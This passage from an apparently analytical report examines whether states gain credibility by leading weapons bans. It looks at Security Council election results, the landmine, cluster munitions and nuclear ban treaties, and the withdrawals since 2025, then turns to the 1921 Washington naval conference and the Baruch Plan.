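| 1996 | Sweden (153), Portugal (124, second ballot) | Australia (57, second ballot) | Australia had just played a key part in the nuclear test ban treaty. |
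| 1998 | Canada (131), Netherlands (122) | Greece (87) | Canada had led on landmines. |
| 2000 | Ireland, Norway | Italy | Norway was a well-known peace mediator. |
| 2010 | Germany, Portugal | Canada | Canada had not led on cluster munitions, as Norway had. |
| 2020 | Norway (130), Ireland (128) | Canada (108) | Norway had led on cluster munitions. |
| 2026 | Portugal (134), Austria (131) | Germany (104) | Austria had led the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. |

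The rows for 1998, 2010, 2020 and 2026 appear to show that leading on weapons rules helps a state win a seat. Canada won when it led on weapons and lost when it stopped, and Norway and Austria won after taking up similar causes. After Canada's 2010 defeat, Human Rights Watch, which had campaigned for both the landmine and the cluster munitions treaties, said that it had found a government partner in Ottawa for the first campaign but had to go to Norway for the second, and that other countries could reject Canada because it no longer acted as a leader.

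Portugal is a problem for the claim that leading on norms wins elections, because it is the most successful candidate in the table and did not rely on such leadership. Human Rights Watch itself described Portugal as a country with little international profile, yet Portugal beat Canada that year, as it had beaten Australia in 1996. It then came first in 2026, three votes ahead of Austria, without a comparable role on autonomous weapons.

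Australia's defeat in the 1996 Security Council election is the clearest evidence against the idea that leading on international rules brings a state influence. Australia was a leading supporter of the test ban treaty, which the General Assembly approved by 158 votes to 3 that September. In the Council election that followed, its support fell from 91 votes on the first ballot to 57 on the second. Many diplomats blamed its ambassador, Richard Butler, who had offended people in several earlier negotiations. A state may therefore lose votes by pushing a negotiation to a conclusion. India, the treaty's main opponent, also failed to win a seat that year, losing to Japan by 142 votes to 40.

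#### Canada's victory in 1998

David Malone, who oversaw Canada's campaign at the foreign ministry, concluded that a country's broad reputation is "a poor guide" to whether it will win, and that the candidates' platforms were not critical either. He reached this view even though his role gave him reason to credit Canadian policy for the result. He gives more weight to campaigning. Canada had a popular ambassador in New York, sent out more than a dozen special envoys, and used its membership of the Commonwealth, the French-speaking countries' organisation and the Organization of American States. It spent about US$1.3 million.

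In this campaign, Canada promised to promote "human security" on the Council and presented the landmine treaty as an earlier success of the same kind. Fowler, a Canadian officer, argues in *Canada and the United Nations Security Council* (2017) that the treaty strengthened Canada's credibility as a negotiator, and quotes Annan's praise of Canada for its work on landmines. Praise from the head of the UN is good evidence that Canada gained recognition, but weaker evidence that it gained votes, because Annan had no vote in the election.

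Canada's votes in contested elections to the UN Security Council provide a rough check. Canada won 127 votes in 1988, long before the landmine campaign, when the UN had about 159 members, and 131 votes in 1998, when it had 185. Its share of the membership therefore fell from about 80 to 71 percent. The opponents and the voters were different, so this does not show that the treaty hurt Canada, but there is no sign of a large reward.

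While on the Council, Canada chaired it twice and helped to secure a resolution on protecting civilians in war. If the landmine treaty won Canada even a few decisive votes for its seat, the treaty could have led indirectly to some influence. But Malone thought that only New Zealand and Argentina had made much sustained difference as elected members in the 1990s, mostly on procedure.

#### Austria's victory in 2026

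*Germany kicked off U.N. Security Council for the first time* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Austria's foreign ministry called Austria's election to the council a "strong international sign of confidence" in the country. Austria received 131 votes, according to the full results in Mishra's *Kyrgyzstan wins seat on UN Security Council for first time ever*. Six months earlier, 164 states had voted for Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons, so at least 33 governments that supported the resolution did not vote for Austria in the election.

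Austria had also won a contested seat in 2008, with 133 votes, before it took the subject to the General Assembly. As with Canada, the before-and-after comparison is crude and shows no obvious gain.

Most commentary after the vote tried to explain Germany's defeat instead of Austria's success. The various explanations fit the other elections to different degrees.

The length of the campaign fits the results best. PassBlue's *Five New Countries Elected to the UN Security Council's 2027-28 Term* (2026) reports that Germany announced its candidacy in 2019, years after Austria and Portugal. Canada also entered the 2020 race late. According to the Lowy Institute's *Woe Canada, a second consecutive UN rebuff* (2020), Ireland and Norway had a five-year head start, during which they collected many commitments. The defeated governments offered this explanation and had reason to prefer it, but the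 dates are not in dispute.

Aid predicts votes less consistently. DW's *Germany's UN defeat* (2026) quotes the campaign group ONE, which blamed the loss on repeated cuts to German development aid. Norway's win over Canada in 2020 also fits, since Norway gave about 1 percent of its GDP in aid and Canada gave 0.27 percent. But in 1998 Canada won nine more votes than the Netherlands, even though the Dutch had handed out laminated cards showing that they gave 0.81 percent and Canada only 0.36.

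Germany's position on Gaza may have cost it support. A few African diplomats told PassBlue that its voting record on Palestine may have counted against it, and mentioned its abstention in 2024 when the Assembly backed full Palestinian membership of the UN. But Austria abstained too, so that vote cannot explain why states preferred Austria. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, suggested that Russia had campaigned against Germany over its support for Ukraine. That may have helped Austria, which stressed its military neutrality in its campaign, but Russia's effect on the vote is unclear.

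The explanations also tend to match the interests of the people who offer them. An aid organisation blamed aid cuts, opposition politicians blamed the government's weak defence of international law, and the foreign minister blamed a late start and Russia. None of the explanations that PassBlue and DW collected mentions autonomous weapons. Austria itself campaigned on a long list of issues that included climate, peacekeeping, the rule of law and the regulation of new weapons technologies.

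#### Broken promises

These explanations are hard to check because the ballot is secret and governments mislead candidates about how they will vote. Canada counted about 165 promises in 1998 but received 131 votes. The Dutch had about 155 promises but received 122 votes. Greece believed it had 128 votes but received 87, although about 110 ambassadors had reportedly accepted its invitation to cruise the Greek islands. Italy's ambassador at the time, Paolo Fulci, advised candidates to discount written promises by 10 percent and spoken ones by 20 percent.

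German government sources told DW that Germany had enough commitments to reach a two-thirds majority in 2026. Candidates in an ordinary election lose about a fifth of the votes promised to them. If Germany had just enough commitments, a loss of that size would have left it with about 102 votes, and it received 104. The gap can therefore be explained without a sudden change of opinion about Germany.

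A government that counts friendly assurances, in elections or elsewhere, will overestimate its standing, much as Mercer would expect. Even an honest foreign ministry may not know why a particular state voted for its candidate. Malone reports estimates that up to a third of ambassadors vote without instructions from their capitals or ignore the ones they get, though Dutch officials put the figure at no more than a quarter. Some of these votes are based on personal friendship, and others are traded for support in another election.

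Malone thought that people should almost certainly not measure international prestige by these contests, but that people in New York do to a considerable extent. So winning may raise a state's status among diplomats even if its status had little to do with the win.

#### The Philippines and Kyrgyzstan

Another comparison is the June 2026 race for the Asia-Pacific seat on the UN Security Council, which the Philippines lost to Kyrgyzstan. The Philippines had been active on autonomous weapons and hosted a regional conference on them in Manila in December 2023. Its campaign called for practical approaches to technologies that included autonomous weapons. Kyrgyzstan led the first ballot 105 votes to 85 and won the fourth 142 to 49.

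This shows that work on autonomous weapons is not enough to win a seat, but it is not a clean test of whether such work helps. The Philippines had led less at the UN than Austria had, and Kyrgyzstan had its own arms control credentials as a member of Central Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone. Kyrgyzstan had also never served on the Council, while the Philippines had served four times.

Winning an uncontested seat is even weaker evidence that a state has gained credibility or influence. Trinidad and Tobago, which made the security implications of AI one of its three campaign priorities, received 181 votes, while Zimbabwe received 182 after campaigning on other subjects.

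### What statistical studies find

With enough elections, researchers can separate some of these influences. In *The Determinants of Election to the United Nations Security Council*, Dreher, Gould and colleagues (2014) examined 180 elections from 1970 to 2005, counting one per regional group per year. They modelled the choice in two steps because regional groups nominate candidates before the Assembly votes. The Assembly had a real choice in only 36 of the 180 elections, nine of them in the Western group.

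Within the regional groups, populous countries and countries that had waited longer for a turn did better. Neither factor had a detectable effect when the Assembly decided a contested race. The variable closest to security leadership was the number of troops a state supplied to UN peacekeeping. A 1 percent increase in troops went with a 0.41 percent rise in the probability of election in Asia and a 0.19 percent rise in Africa. Dreher and colleagues found no such effect in the Western group or in contested Assembly votes. The Assembly result counts against the idea that the Assembly rewards service to international security, but Dreher and colleagues urge caution because there are so few contested votes.

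Scharioth (2010), in *Western Democracies in the UN*, studied how 21 Western countries, a group closer to the states in question, did in contested elections to UN councils and committees between 1990 and 2006. A combined measure of military and economic power best explained their success, and already holding a seat also helped. Germany's defeat shows that power does not guarantee a win. But if powerful states win more often, a study of leadership on norms has to account for their power first.

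The newest study, Uzonyi's *Regional Group Democracy and Election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025), is somewhat more encouraging. It used data on all eligible states since 1948 and found that states more democratic than the rest of their regional group were more likely to win a seat. In any given year, the most democratic states relative to their groups had an estimated chance of winning about five percentage points higher than the least democratic. That is a sizeable difference when the average chance is 3 percent, but adding democracy to the model improved its predictions only slightly. Uzonyi's explanation is that states want Council members who will seek peaceful settlements and keep their commitments, which is close to what this report calls credibility. However, Western candidates are nearly all democracies, so the finding does little to explain why one of them beats another.

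None of these studies measured whether a state had led on a new norm. Adding that to the data would not be easy, because only a handful of states have led on weapons treaties and then run in a contested election. An analysis of nine Western contests could miss a real advantage of ten votes, enough to decide several of the races in the table.

### What survey experiments find

Experiments avoid the problem that leaders differ from other states, because researchers randomly choose who hears about a state's good deed. In one experiment on foreign aid, researchers surveyed 1,176 Americans on 1 June 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. About a quarter received no information. The others read an invented news report that Britain, China or India was sending the United States a cargo plane of medical supplies. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 100, how much respect other countries had for each of several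 states.

India's rating rose by 8.4 points among people who read that India had sent the plane, and China's rose by 6.6 points among those who read that China had sent it. Britain's rose by only 1.5 points when it was named as the donor, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that people already thought of Britain as a country that gives aid, so they learned nothing new from the report, though Britain's rating was also high to begin with.

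The experiment also measured status relative to other states. When India gave aid, Britain's rating rose by 4.2 points although Britain had done nothing, which offset about half of India's gain over Britain. India narrowed the gap with the United States by 6.2 points, but people still ranked the countries in the same order.

This is reasonable evidence that a symbolic act can raise a state's status, at least among the public and for a few minutes. The respondents were Americans judging a gift to their own country, and they did not have to act on their opinion. Aid also differs from drafting a treaty, because a treaty requires other states to give something up. But if the result applies to norms, it suggests that the states most likely to lead have the least to gain. People already expect Norway or Austria to support disarmament, so an initiative from either would surprise them less than one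 from a country with a large arms industry.

### What a convincing test would look like

A good test would start before the state launched its initiative. Researchers would ask diplomats from many countries, in confidence, which states they would consult on a weapons question, which they would trust to chair a negotiation, and which they would expect to keep a promise. They would repeat the questions each year without mentioning the initiative. The answers would measure influence, status and credibility separately, whereas election results combine them.

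Researchers would also need comparison states. Suppose that before Austria leads on autonomous weapons, 20 of 100 diplomats say they would consult it, and three years later 35 say so. If the figure for Switzerland and Ireland rises from 20 to 30 over the same period, perhaps because weapons have become a more pressing subject, Austria's gain from leading is closer to 5 than to 15. The researchers would have to choose the comparison states in advance, since otherwise they could pick the ones that made Austria look best.

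The survey would include subjects unrelated to weapons, such as fisheries or trade, to find out whether the gain carries over. A gain on weapons alone would suggest that diplomats value Austria's expertise. A gain on every subject would be better evidence of a general reputation, though a good new ambassador could produce the same pattern.

Rotating posts could help with the problem that leaders select themselves. The presidency of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva passes from state to state in alphabetical order, so trusted and active countries do not get it sooner than others. Researchers could compare states that have just held the presidency with states still waiting. This would measure the effect of chairing, which is only part of leading on a norm. A short turn in a deadlocked forum may also be too little to change anyone's opinion.

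For initiatives already under way, the best evidence would probably be internal government documents. A government's instruction to its delegation in New York to vote for Canada in the 1998 Security Council election because of the landmine treaty would be stronger evidence than any vote total. A few dozen voting instructions, including those that gave other reasons, could show how much the treaty mattered. Until governments release such records, anyone who claims that a state gained from leading should at least identify who changed their behaviour towards it and explain why they would not have done so anyway.

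## What happened when middle powers led weapons bans without the great powers?

Since 1996, middle powers have led three successful campaigns for treaties banning a type of weapon, with most of the great powers opposed or absent. Canada led on antipersonnel landmines, Norway on cluster munitions, and Austria, Mexico, Ireland and several others on nuclear weapons. All three treaties are in force, so they can help show what a state gains from leading an initiative that succeeds, at least formally.

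The table is current to the end of 2026. Most of the figures for landmines and cluster munitions come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and Mines Action Canada (2026), which summarize yearly monitoring reports by the campaigns against these weapons. The number of parties to the nuclear treaty comes from the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

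| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of adoption | 1997 | 2008 | 2017 |
| In force since | 1999 | 2010 | 2021 |
| Parties | 162 | 112 | 75 |
| What parties have destroyed | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions | Nothing |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | At least 6,929, including victims of other explosives left over from war | At least 1,063 | None from use |
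| Governments that recently used the weapon | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine | None |

Ukraine is a party to the landmine treaty but not the one on cluster munitions. The other governments in the last row have not joined the treaties that ban the weapons they used.

### Canada and landmines

By the early 1990s, landmines were killing or injuring as many as 25,000 people a year, according to the estimate in Lawson (1997). Bob Lawson headed the conventional arms section of Canada's foreign ministry and worked on the ban, so his is an insider's account. A mine cost about three US dollars to make and up to 800 to clear.

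The CCW already restricted landmines, and its parties met in Vienna in autumn 1995 to review the rules. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of more than 350 non-governmental organisations (NGOs), wanted a total ban, and so did the UN secretary-general. But under the consensus rule, the review ended the next spring with only small improvements, and landmines remained legal.

Canada's foreign minister at the time, André Ouellet, wanted to destroy the army's landmine stockpile, but the defence minister would accept only a moratorium (Collins 1998, *The Ottawa Process*). Ouellet then announced a "personal view" that every country should ban the mines. Lawson faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada, a coalition of campaign groups, which flooded the minister's office with messages congratulating it on its new policy. In January 1996 Canada formally backed a ban and stopped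 producing, transferring and using the mines.

That October, 74 states attended a conference in Ottawa, and 50 of them, including the United States, Britain and France, signed a declaration in favour of a ban as soon as possible. In the closing speech, Ouellet's successor, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to negotiate a treaty with Canada and sign it by December 1997, fourteen months later.

Many diplomats were unhappy, including some whose governments wanted a ban. They doubted it was wise to move so fast and objected that Canada was acting unilaterally, since the delegates had agreed only to the weaker declaration. But the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and the campaigners endorsed the plan at once, and Axworthy got a standing ovation. Although campaigners usually dislike unilateral action by governments, they described Canada's action as leadership.

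The objection is accurate about Axworthy's speech. Canada used its position as host to set a deadline and a venue that the conference had not agreed to, and a middle power can hope for little more control over procedure than that. But states were free to decline the invitation. Canada also soon shared the work with at least ten other states, including Austria, Germany, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa, so the process was no longer just a Canadian project.

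All five permanent members of the Security Council opposed the process at first. Russia and China rejected any ban. The United States, Britain and France supported one in principle but wanted to negotiate it in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that had 61 members and also worked by consensus. Lawson reports that campaigners made landmines an election issue in Britain and France, and that both countries' new governments joined the process in 1997. That June, 97 states signed a declaration in Brussels that committed them to negotiations in Oslo and the signing in Ottawa.

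The United States joined the Oslo talks at the last minute and wanted an exception for mines in South Korea. Canada was tempted to allow something similar. Axworthy had told a magazine in July that there might be room for "some exceptionality", and in the final hours in Oslo Canada supported giving the Americans more time. Mines Action Canada issued a press release accusing the government of selling out, even though its own chair, Valerie Warmington, was a member of the Canadian delegation. The final treaty contained no exception for Korea, and the United States did not sign it. Canada seems to have been more willing to compromise than its later reputation suggests, and the campaigners were partly responsible for the strict ban that earned Canada that reputation.

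In early December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). It entered into force in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. Canada ratified it on the first day and had already destroyed its 92,551 mines.

Most members have kept their promises. Of the 162 parties, 157 report that they have no stockpile, and 32 have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. The effect on casualties is harder to measure. The figure of 25,000 a year was a rough estimate, and the 6,929 for 2025 includes only recorded casualties, so comparing them doesn't give the size of the decline. The recorded number has also risen for three years in a row, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). About half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and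 Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty.

Canada received much recognition. People still call the agreement the Ottawa Treaty, and the prime minister mentioned it when Canada won its Security Council seat in 1998. But Canada shared the credit with the campaigners it had relied on. The 1997 Nobel Peace Prize went to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, and the Nobel committee attributed the treaty largely to their work.

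The relationship with the campaigners also soured. Collins quotes two Canadian scholars, Hampson and Oliver, who disliked Axworthy's "pulpit rhetoric" and thought the government would come to regret the partnership. They reported that many officials felt betrayed when NGO leaders denounced Canada's human rights policy at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Vancouver. The foreign ministry's own review was more flattering and concluded that middle powers had made headway with the campaign. But only 201 of the 2,400 people at the signing events answered its main survey, and most of those it consulted already supported the treaty.

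### Norway and cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Some do not explode on landing and can kill people decades later. In November 2006 the CCW's parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on them, and Norway invited willing governments to Oslo.

In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo committed to concluding a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. After further conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, Ireland hosted and chaired the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008, and governments signed the treaty in Oslo that December. Norway followed Canada's method of setting an early deadline, holding a series of conferences and working closely with campaigners. It knew this method well because it had been one of the core states on landmines and had hosted the final negotiations for that treaty in 1997. Britain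 and France joined the cluster munitions treaty, while the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

Members have obeyed this treaty even better than the landmine ban. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed case of a party using, producing or transferring cluster munitions after joining. Forty-two parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained 179 million bomblets. Many members probably had no plans to use the weapon when they joined, but those that destroyed stockpiles did give something up.

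The treaty has had much less effect on states that did not join. According to The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*, cluster munitions caused 1,063 casualties in 2025, the third-highest annual total on record. The highest was 1,172 in 2022. At least 927 of the 2025 casualties were in Ukraine, where both armies use the weapon. Russia has long argued that cluster munitions are lawful and that the harm comes from using them improperly.

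Eighteen countries outside the treaty still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so. One of them, Israel, announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, but Israel has since resumed production under a contract with the US Department of Defense. In August 2026, the US State Department told Congress of a plan to transfer almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026).

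Norway's gain is hard to separate from the standing it already had as a peace mediator. It did gain credibility with campaigners, who came to see it as the partner Canada had once been. It has also kept funding the cause, committing 580 million kroner in August 2026 to protecting civilians from landmines and explosive remnants of war, according to Counter-IED Report. Part of the money is for advocacy to strengthen treaties such as the landmine ban.

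Other countries now do some of the leading. Laos, the country most contaminated by cluster munitions, presided over the treaty's review conference in September 2026. VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted* reports that delegations from 91 countries attended and that the conference unanimously adopted a five-year plan. Shared leadership is good for the treaty, but it probably leaves Norway with less of the credit.

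### Austria, Mexico and the nuclear ban

The Conference on Disarmament, where the great powers had wanted to negotiate on landmines, has not produced a treaty since 1996. States that wanted faster nuclear disarmament therefore looked elsewhere. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. The conferences presented nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem, much as campaigners had done with landmines.

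Austria, Mexico, Ireland, Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa then took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where the nuclear powers could not block a vote, instead of setting up talks outside the UN. In December 2016 the Assembly called a conference to negotiate a ban. The conference could also decide by vote, and on 7 July 2017 it adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against. Norway, also a NATO member, had hosted the first of the humanitarian conferences but stayed away.

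No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, and all nine states that have or are believed to have them boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. Another 46 states attended as observers, which does not commit them to anything. The treaty has 75 parties, and a further 26 states have signed but not ratified it.

So far the treaty has not led to the destruction of any nuclear weapons. Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) reports that the UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters at the conference that states were still improving their arsenals and in some cases expanding them. The parties urged the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command and early warning systems. They also agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests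 with donors, but put off creating a trust fund.

Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers. She cited Britain, which had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France, which had widened its compensation law in the week of the conference. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that either government acted because of the conference, and Parke's organisation has an interest in saying that they did. Both measures concern the victims of past tests, and neither affects the weapons the two countries have today.

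It is hard to identify anything that the states that led this treaty gained from it in particular. The Nobel Peace Prize again went to a campaign, Parke's, and several governments shared any remaining credit. South Africa presided over the review conference, which is a mark of status, but it already had a stronger reason for its credibility on the subject, as the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them.

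Austria, Ireland and Mexico were core states in the landmine ban, helped to lead on cluster munitions and then sponsored the nuclear ban. Austria has since raised autonomous weapons at the General Assembly. This record supports the idea that a leading state gains expertise and contacts it can use again, though most of the contacts are with governments that already agree with it. The three states' experience was not enough to bring any nuclear-armed state to the talks on the nuclear ban.

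### Do the bans change states that never joined?

The political scientist Adam Bower gives the most hopeful answer, arguing that such treaties also change the conduct of states that haven't joined them. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of his book *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower sees law as part of a wider social system, where a treaty coordinates what states already want but can also introduce new ideas about how they should behave.

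Once most states have accepted a clear rule, they also judge outsiders by it. A government that never signed the landmine treaty may find it easier to stop using mines than to keep defending their use. Bower concludes that the treaty changed the behaviour of its members without great powers to enforce it, and also that of some non-members, including the United States.

If he is right, the absence of the great powers matters less than it seems. Canada and its partners would have influenced American policy, though only on landmines, even though the United States did not sign the treaty.

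The United States fits the argument for part of the period since 1997. Global Rift reports that for years even the major states outside the treaty largely avoided using antipersonnel mines. President Biden's administration initially aimed to join the treaty, according to Common Dreams' *'Truly Barbaric'* (2025). It would have had little reason to adopt this aim if it had felt no pressure from the norm.

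However, some of the American restraint is older than the treaty. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before governments signed the treaty in Ottawa. The early campaign for a ban might have caused that decision, since an American veterans' group had begun pressing for one in 1991. US forces may also have had little military use for mines in those years, so it is hard to say how often they would have laid them without the norm.

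US restraint has also proved reversible. In late 2024 the Biden administration announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which seemed to end the export moratorium, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). In 2025 the Trump administration undid earlier limits on use. US aircraft may have scattered mines in Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The evidence from Iran concerns anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, so it is not clear that the United States broke the treaty's norm, which it had never formally accepted.

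Russia is much harder to reconcile with Bower's argument. It rejected the idea of a ban in the 1990s, and Ukraine's foreign ministry accuses it of using antipersonnel mines extensively since 2014. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that Russian mines have caused thousands of casualties since the full-scale invasion in 2022. Russian forces around the city of Kherson converted commercial drones to drop mines, killing dozens of civilians and injuring hundreds. Any social pressure from the treaty had no visible effect on how Russia fought this war.

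The two records suggest that a ban can restrain an outsider that wants the members' approval and does not badly need the weapon. The United States met both conditions for some years. Russia met neither after 2022, and it probably never cared much about the members' approval on this subject. Bower's argument therefore seems right about some states some of the time. Such restraint would still be an achievement for a treaty that no great power helped to start, but a state that leads a ban should not count on it in a war.

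### The withdrawals since 2025

Before 2025, no state had left either the landmine treaty or the cluster munitions treaty. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect on 6 March of that year, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June that they were leaving the landmine treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. That treaty requires six months' notice, so all five had left by the end of February 2026. They cited the "security situation in our region", according to Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). All five border Russia or lie close to it.

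At least 22 member states, the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed deep concern, but none of the five governments changed its position.

Among them, Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland intends to begin producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's order would equal more than a quarter of all the mines that members have destroyed since the treaty began. Polish officials have also talked of exporting mines to allies.

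Ukraine could not leave the treaty, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the withdrawing state is at war. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ended. It has since produced and used new mines, including some that drones can drop. The treaty does not allow suspension. Responsible Statecraft points out that the negotiators of 1997 considered letting members suspend it during a war against a non-member and firmly rejected the idea. Austria, France, Ireland, Norway, Switzerland and Britain were among the states that objected to Ukraine's decision.

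The losses were limited. By the end of 2026 the landmine treaty had 162 parties. Lebanon had recently joined in the middle of a conflict, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined the year before. The cluster munitions treaty had lost one member and gained another, Vanuatu, although a July 2026 conference paper (Convention on Cluster Munitions 2026) called the withdrawal a challenge to the norm. None of the eleven core states that Lawson listed in 1997 has left the landmine treaty. Norway stayed in despite its own border with Russia. That is stronger evidence of its sincerity than anything it did in 2007 or 2008, when its promises were easier to keep.

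The five states that left the treaty followed its withdrawal procedure and gave their reasons in public, which suggests that they still recognised the norm. But they had evidently not internalised it, since their governments reconsidered the ban as soon as they feared an invasion.

The second reading matters more for anyone planning a ban without the great powers. Russia was free to lay mines because it had never joined, and its conduct made membership look dangerous to its neighbours. The absence of a great power was easy to overlook in 1997, when it allowed the other states to agree on a strict text quickly, but it became a serious weakness almost thirty years later. The cluster munitions treaty has the same weakness, and so would a treaty on autonomous weapons that the main military powers refused to join.

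### Did Canada's standing last?

By 2012 some Canadians thought their country had wasted the standing it had gained from the landmine ban. CIPS's *Canada and the Landmine Issue, Twenty Years On* (2012), a blog post from a policy centre at the University of Ottawa, complained that Canadian delegations to landmine meetings had been shrinking for years and contributed almost no ideas. It said people abroad were asking, "Where is Canada?" The post blamed this partly on domestic politics, because the Conservative government associated the issue with Axworthy, a Liberal.

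Canada still ranked about fifth among donors in 2012, but most of its contribution went to Afghanistan, where it had troops, and it gave little to countries such as Cambodia and Mozambique that it had once helped. A state can apparently keep paying and still lose influence if its diplomats stop doing the work that made others consult it. The post is limited evidence for this, because it is a single opinion and gives no figures for the delegations.

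More recently, Canada's funding for mine action (clearing mines, helping victims and related work) also fell 31 percent, from 54.9 million dollars in 2023 to 37.9 million in 2024, according to *Landmines and Leadership* (Delorme and Aziz, 2026). A few large grants could move the total in either direction, so two years of figures are not enough to show a trend. Delorme and Aziz work for a charity that clears mines, and they want the government to restore the funding. They argue that doing so, and championing the treaty more actively, would strengthen Canada's diplomatic influence, but they give no example of Canada gaining influence this way.

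The withdrawals were a rough test of how much influence Canada had left. All five departing states are its NATO allies. Canada leads the alliance's multinational force in Latvia, which gave the Latvian government strong reason to listen to it, but Latvia still left. This does not prove that Canada's neglect of the issue was to blame, because nobody else's objections worked either and it is unclear how hard Canada pressed. Governments preparing for a possible invasion would probably have left even if Canada had been more attentive.

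Canada's reputation as the country behind the ban has lasted better than its influence. In December 2026, on the anniversary of the signing, Global Rift treated the treaty's future as a question above all for Canada, and the Canadian government still calls the treaty "a core priority". Delorme and Aziz describe Canada as a leading champion of the treaty in the same article that reports the cut. People still expect more from Canada on landmines than from other donors of its size. Campaigners can use that expectation to press the Canadian government for money and attention, but there is little sign that the government can use it to change what other states do.

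## What happened when a leader tried to bring the great powers in?

The landmine and cluster munitions bans left out the states most able to use those weapons on a large scale. A leader can instead start by looking for terms that the strongest states will accept. The United States tried this with battleships in 1921, atomic bombs in 1946 and anti-satellite missiles in 2022. Ireland tried it on the spread of nuclear weapons, and Britain on biological weapons, though an American decision soon overshadowed the British proposal.

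### Battleships, 1921 to 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all adding to their battle fleets. A U.S. Navy history recounts that President Woodrow Wilson wanted more than 50 new first-line ships, enough to overtake the British fleet, and that voters rejected his agenda. His successor, Warren Harding, saw a political advantage in supporting arms limitation, which was popular. Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the other naval powers to a conference in Washington.

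Hughes opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 with a specific offer. The United States, Britain and Japan would stop building capital ships, the largest warships of the time, and destroy more than half of the tonnage they had built or were building. Their fleets would then stay at a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6, respectively, for ten years, according to Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (April 1922), a commentary.

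The Japanese delegation put the existing strength of the British, American and Japanese fleets at 147 to 100 to 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. By those figures, Hughes was asking Britain to give up a 47 percent lead over the United States. Britain still accepted the main terms because many of its ships were becoming obsolete and it most feared a continued building race with the Americans.

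Japan's figures supported a claim to about 7 tons of warships for every 10 American tons. It offered to accept 6 if Britain and the United States limited the defences of their forward bases in the western Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that Hughes agreed because he expected Congress to refuse money for major bases on Guam and in the Philippines anyway. The deal left Japan the dominant naval power in its region.

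The governments signed the naval treaty on 6 February 1922, about twelve weeks after Hughes spoke. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The governments could not agree on how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines each navy could have, and they kept competing in those. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended in 1936.

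The United States gained equality with the British fleet without having to pay for Wilson's ships. It also made gains on other issues. *Washington Naval Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a separate treaty on Pacific islands that in effect replaced Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan, which Washington had disliked. Another treaty committed nine governments to respect China's territory. But the same governments negotiated all of this at one conference, so these gains look like parts of a single bargain. They are weak evidence that Hughes's naval offer gave the United States a reputation it could use elsewhere.

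Some historians see the conference as a sign of how active the United States was internationally. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* quotes Warren Cohen's judgement that the country was more engaged in international affairs in the 1920s than in any other peacetime era. But Cohen's remark covers the whole decade, and a country can be very engaged without others deferring to it.

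### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. That March, a group of American officials and scientists produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped. It proposed an international authority to control all dangerous atomic activity. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, so it could work only if the Soviet Union was willing to take part.

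Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the UN on 14 June. He had added punishments for violators that no state could veto. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the UN, and its Security Council veto was its main protection there.

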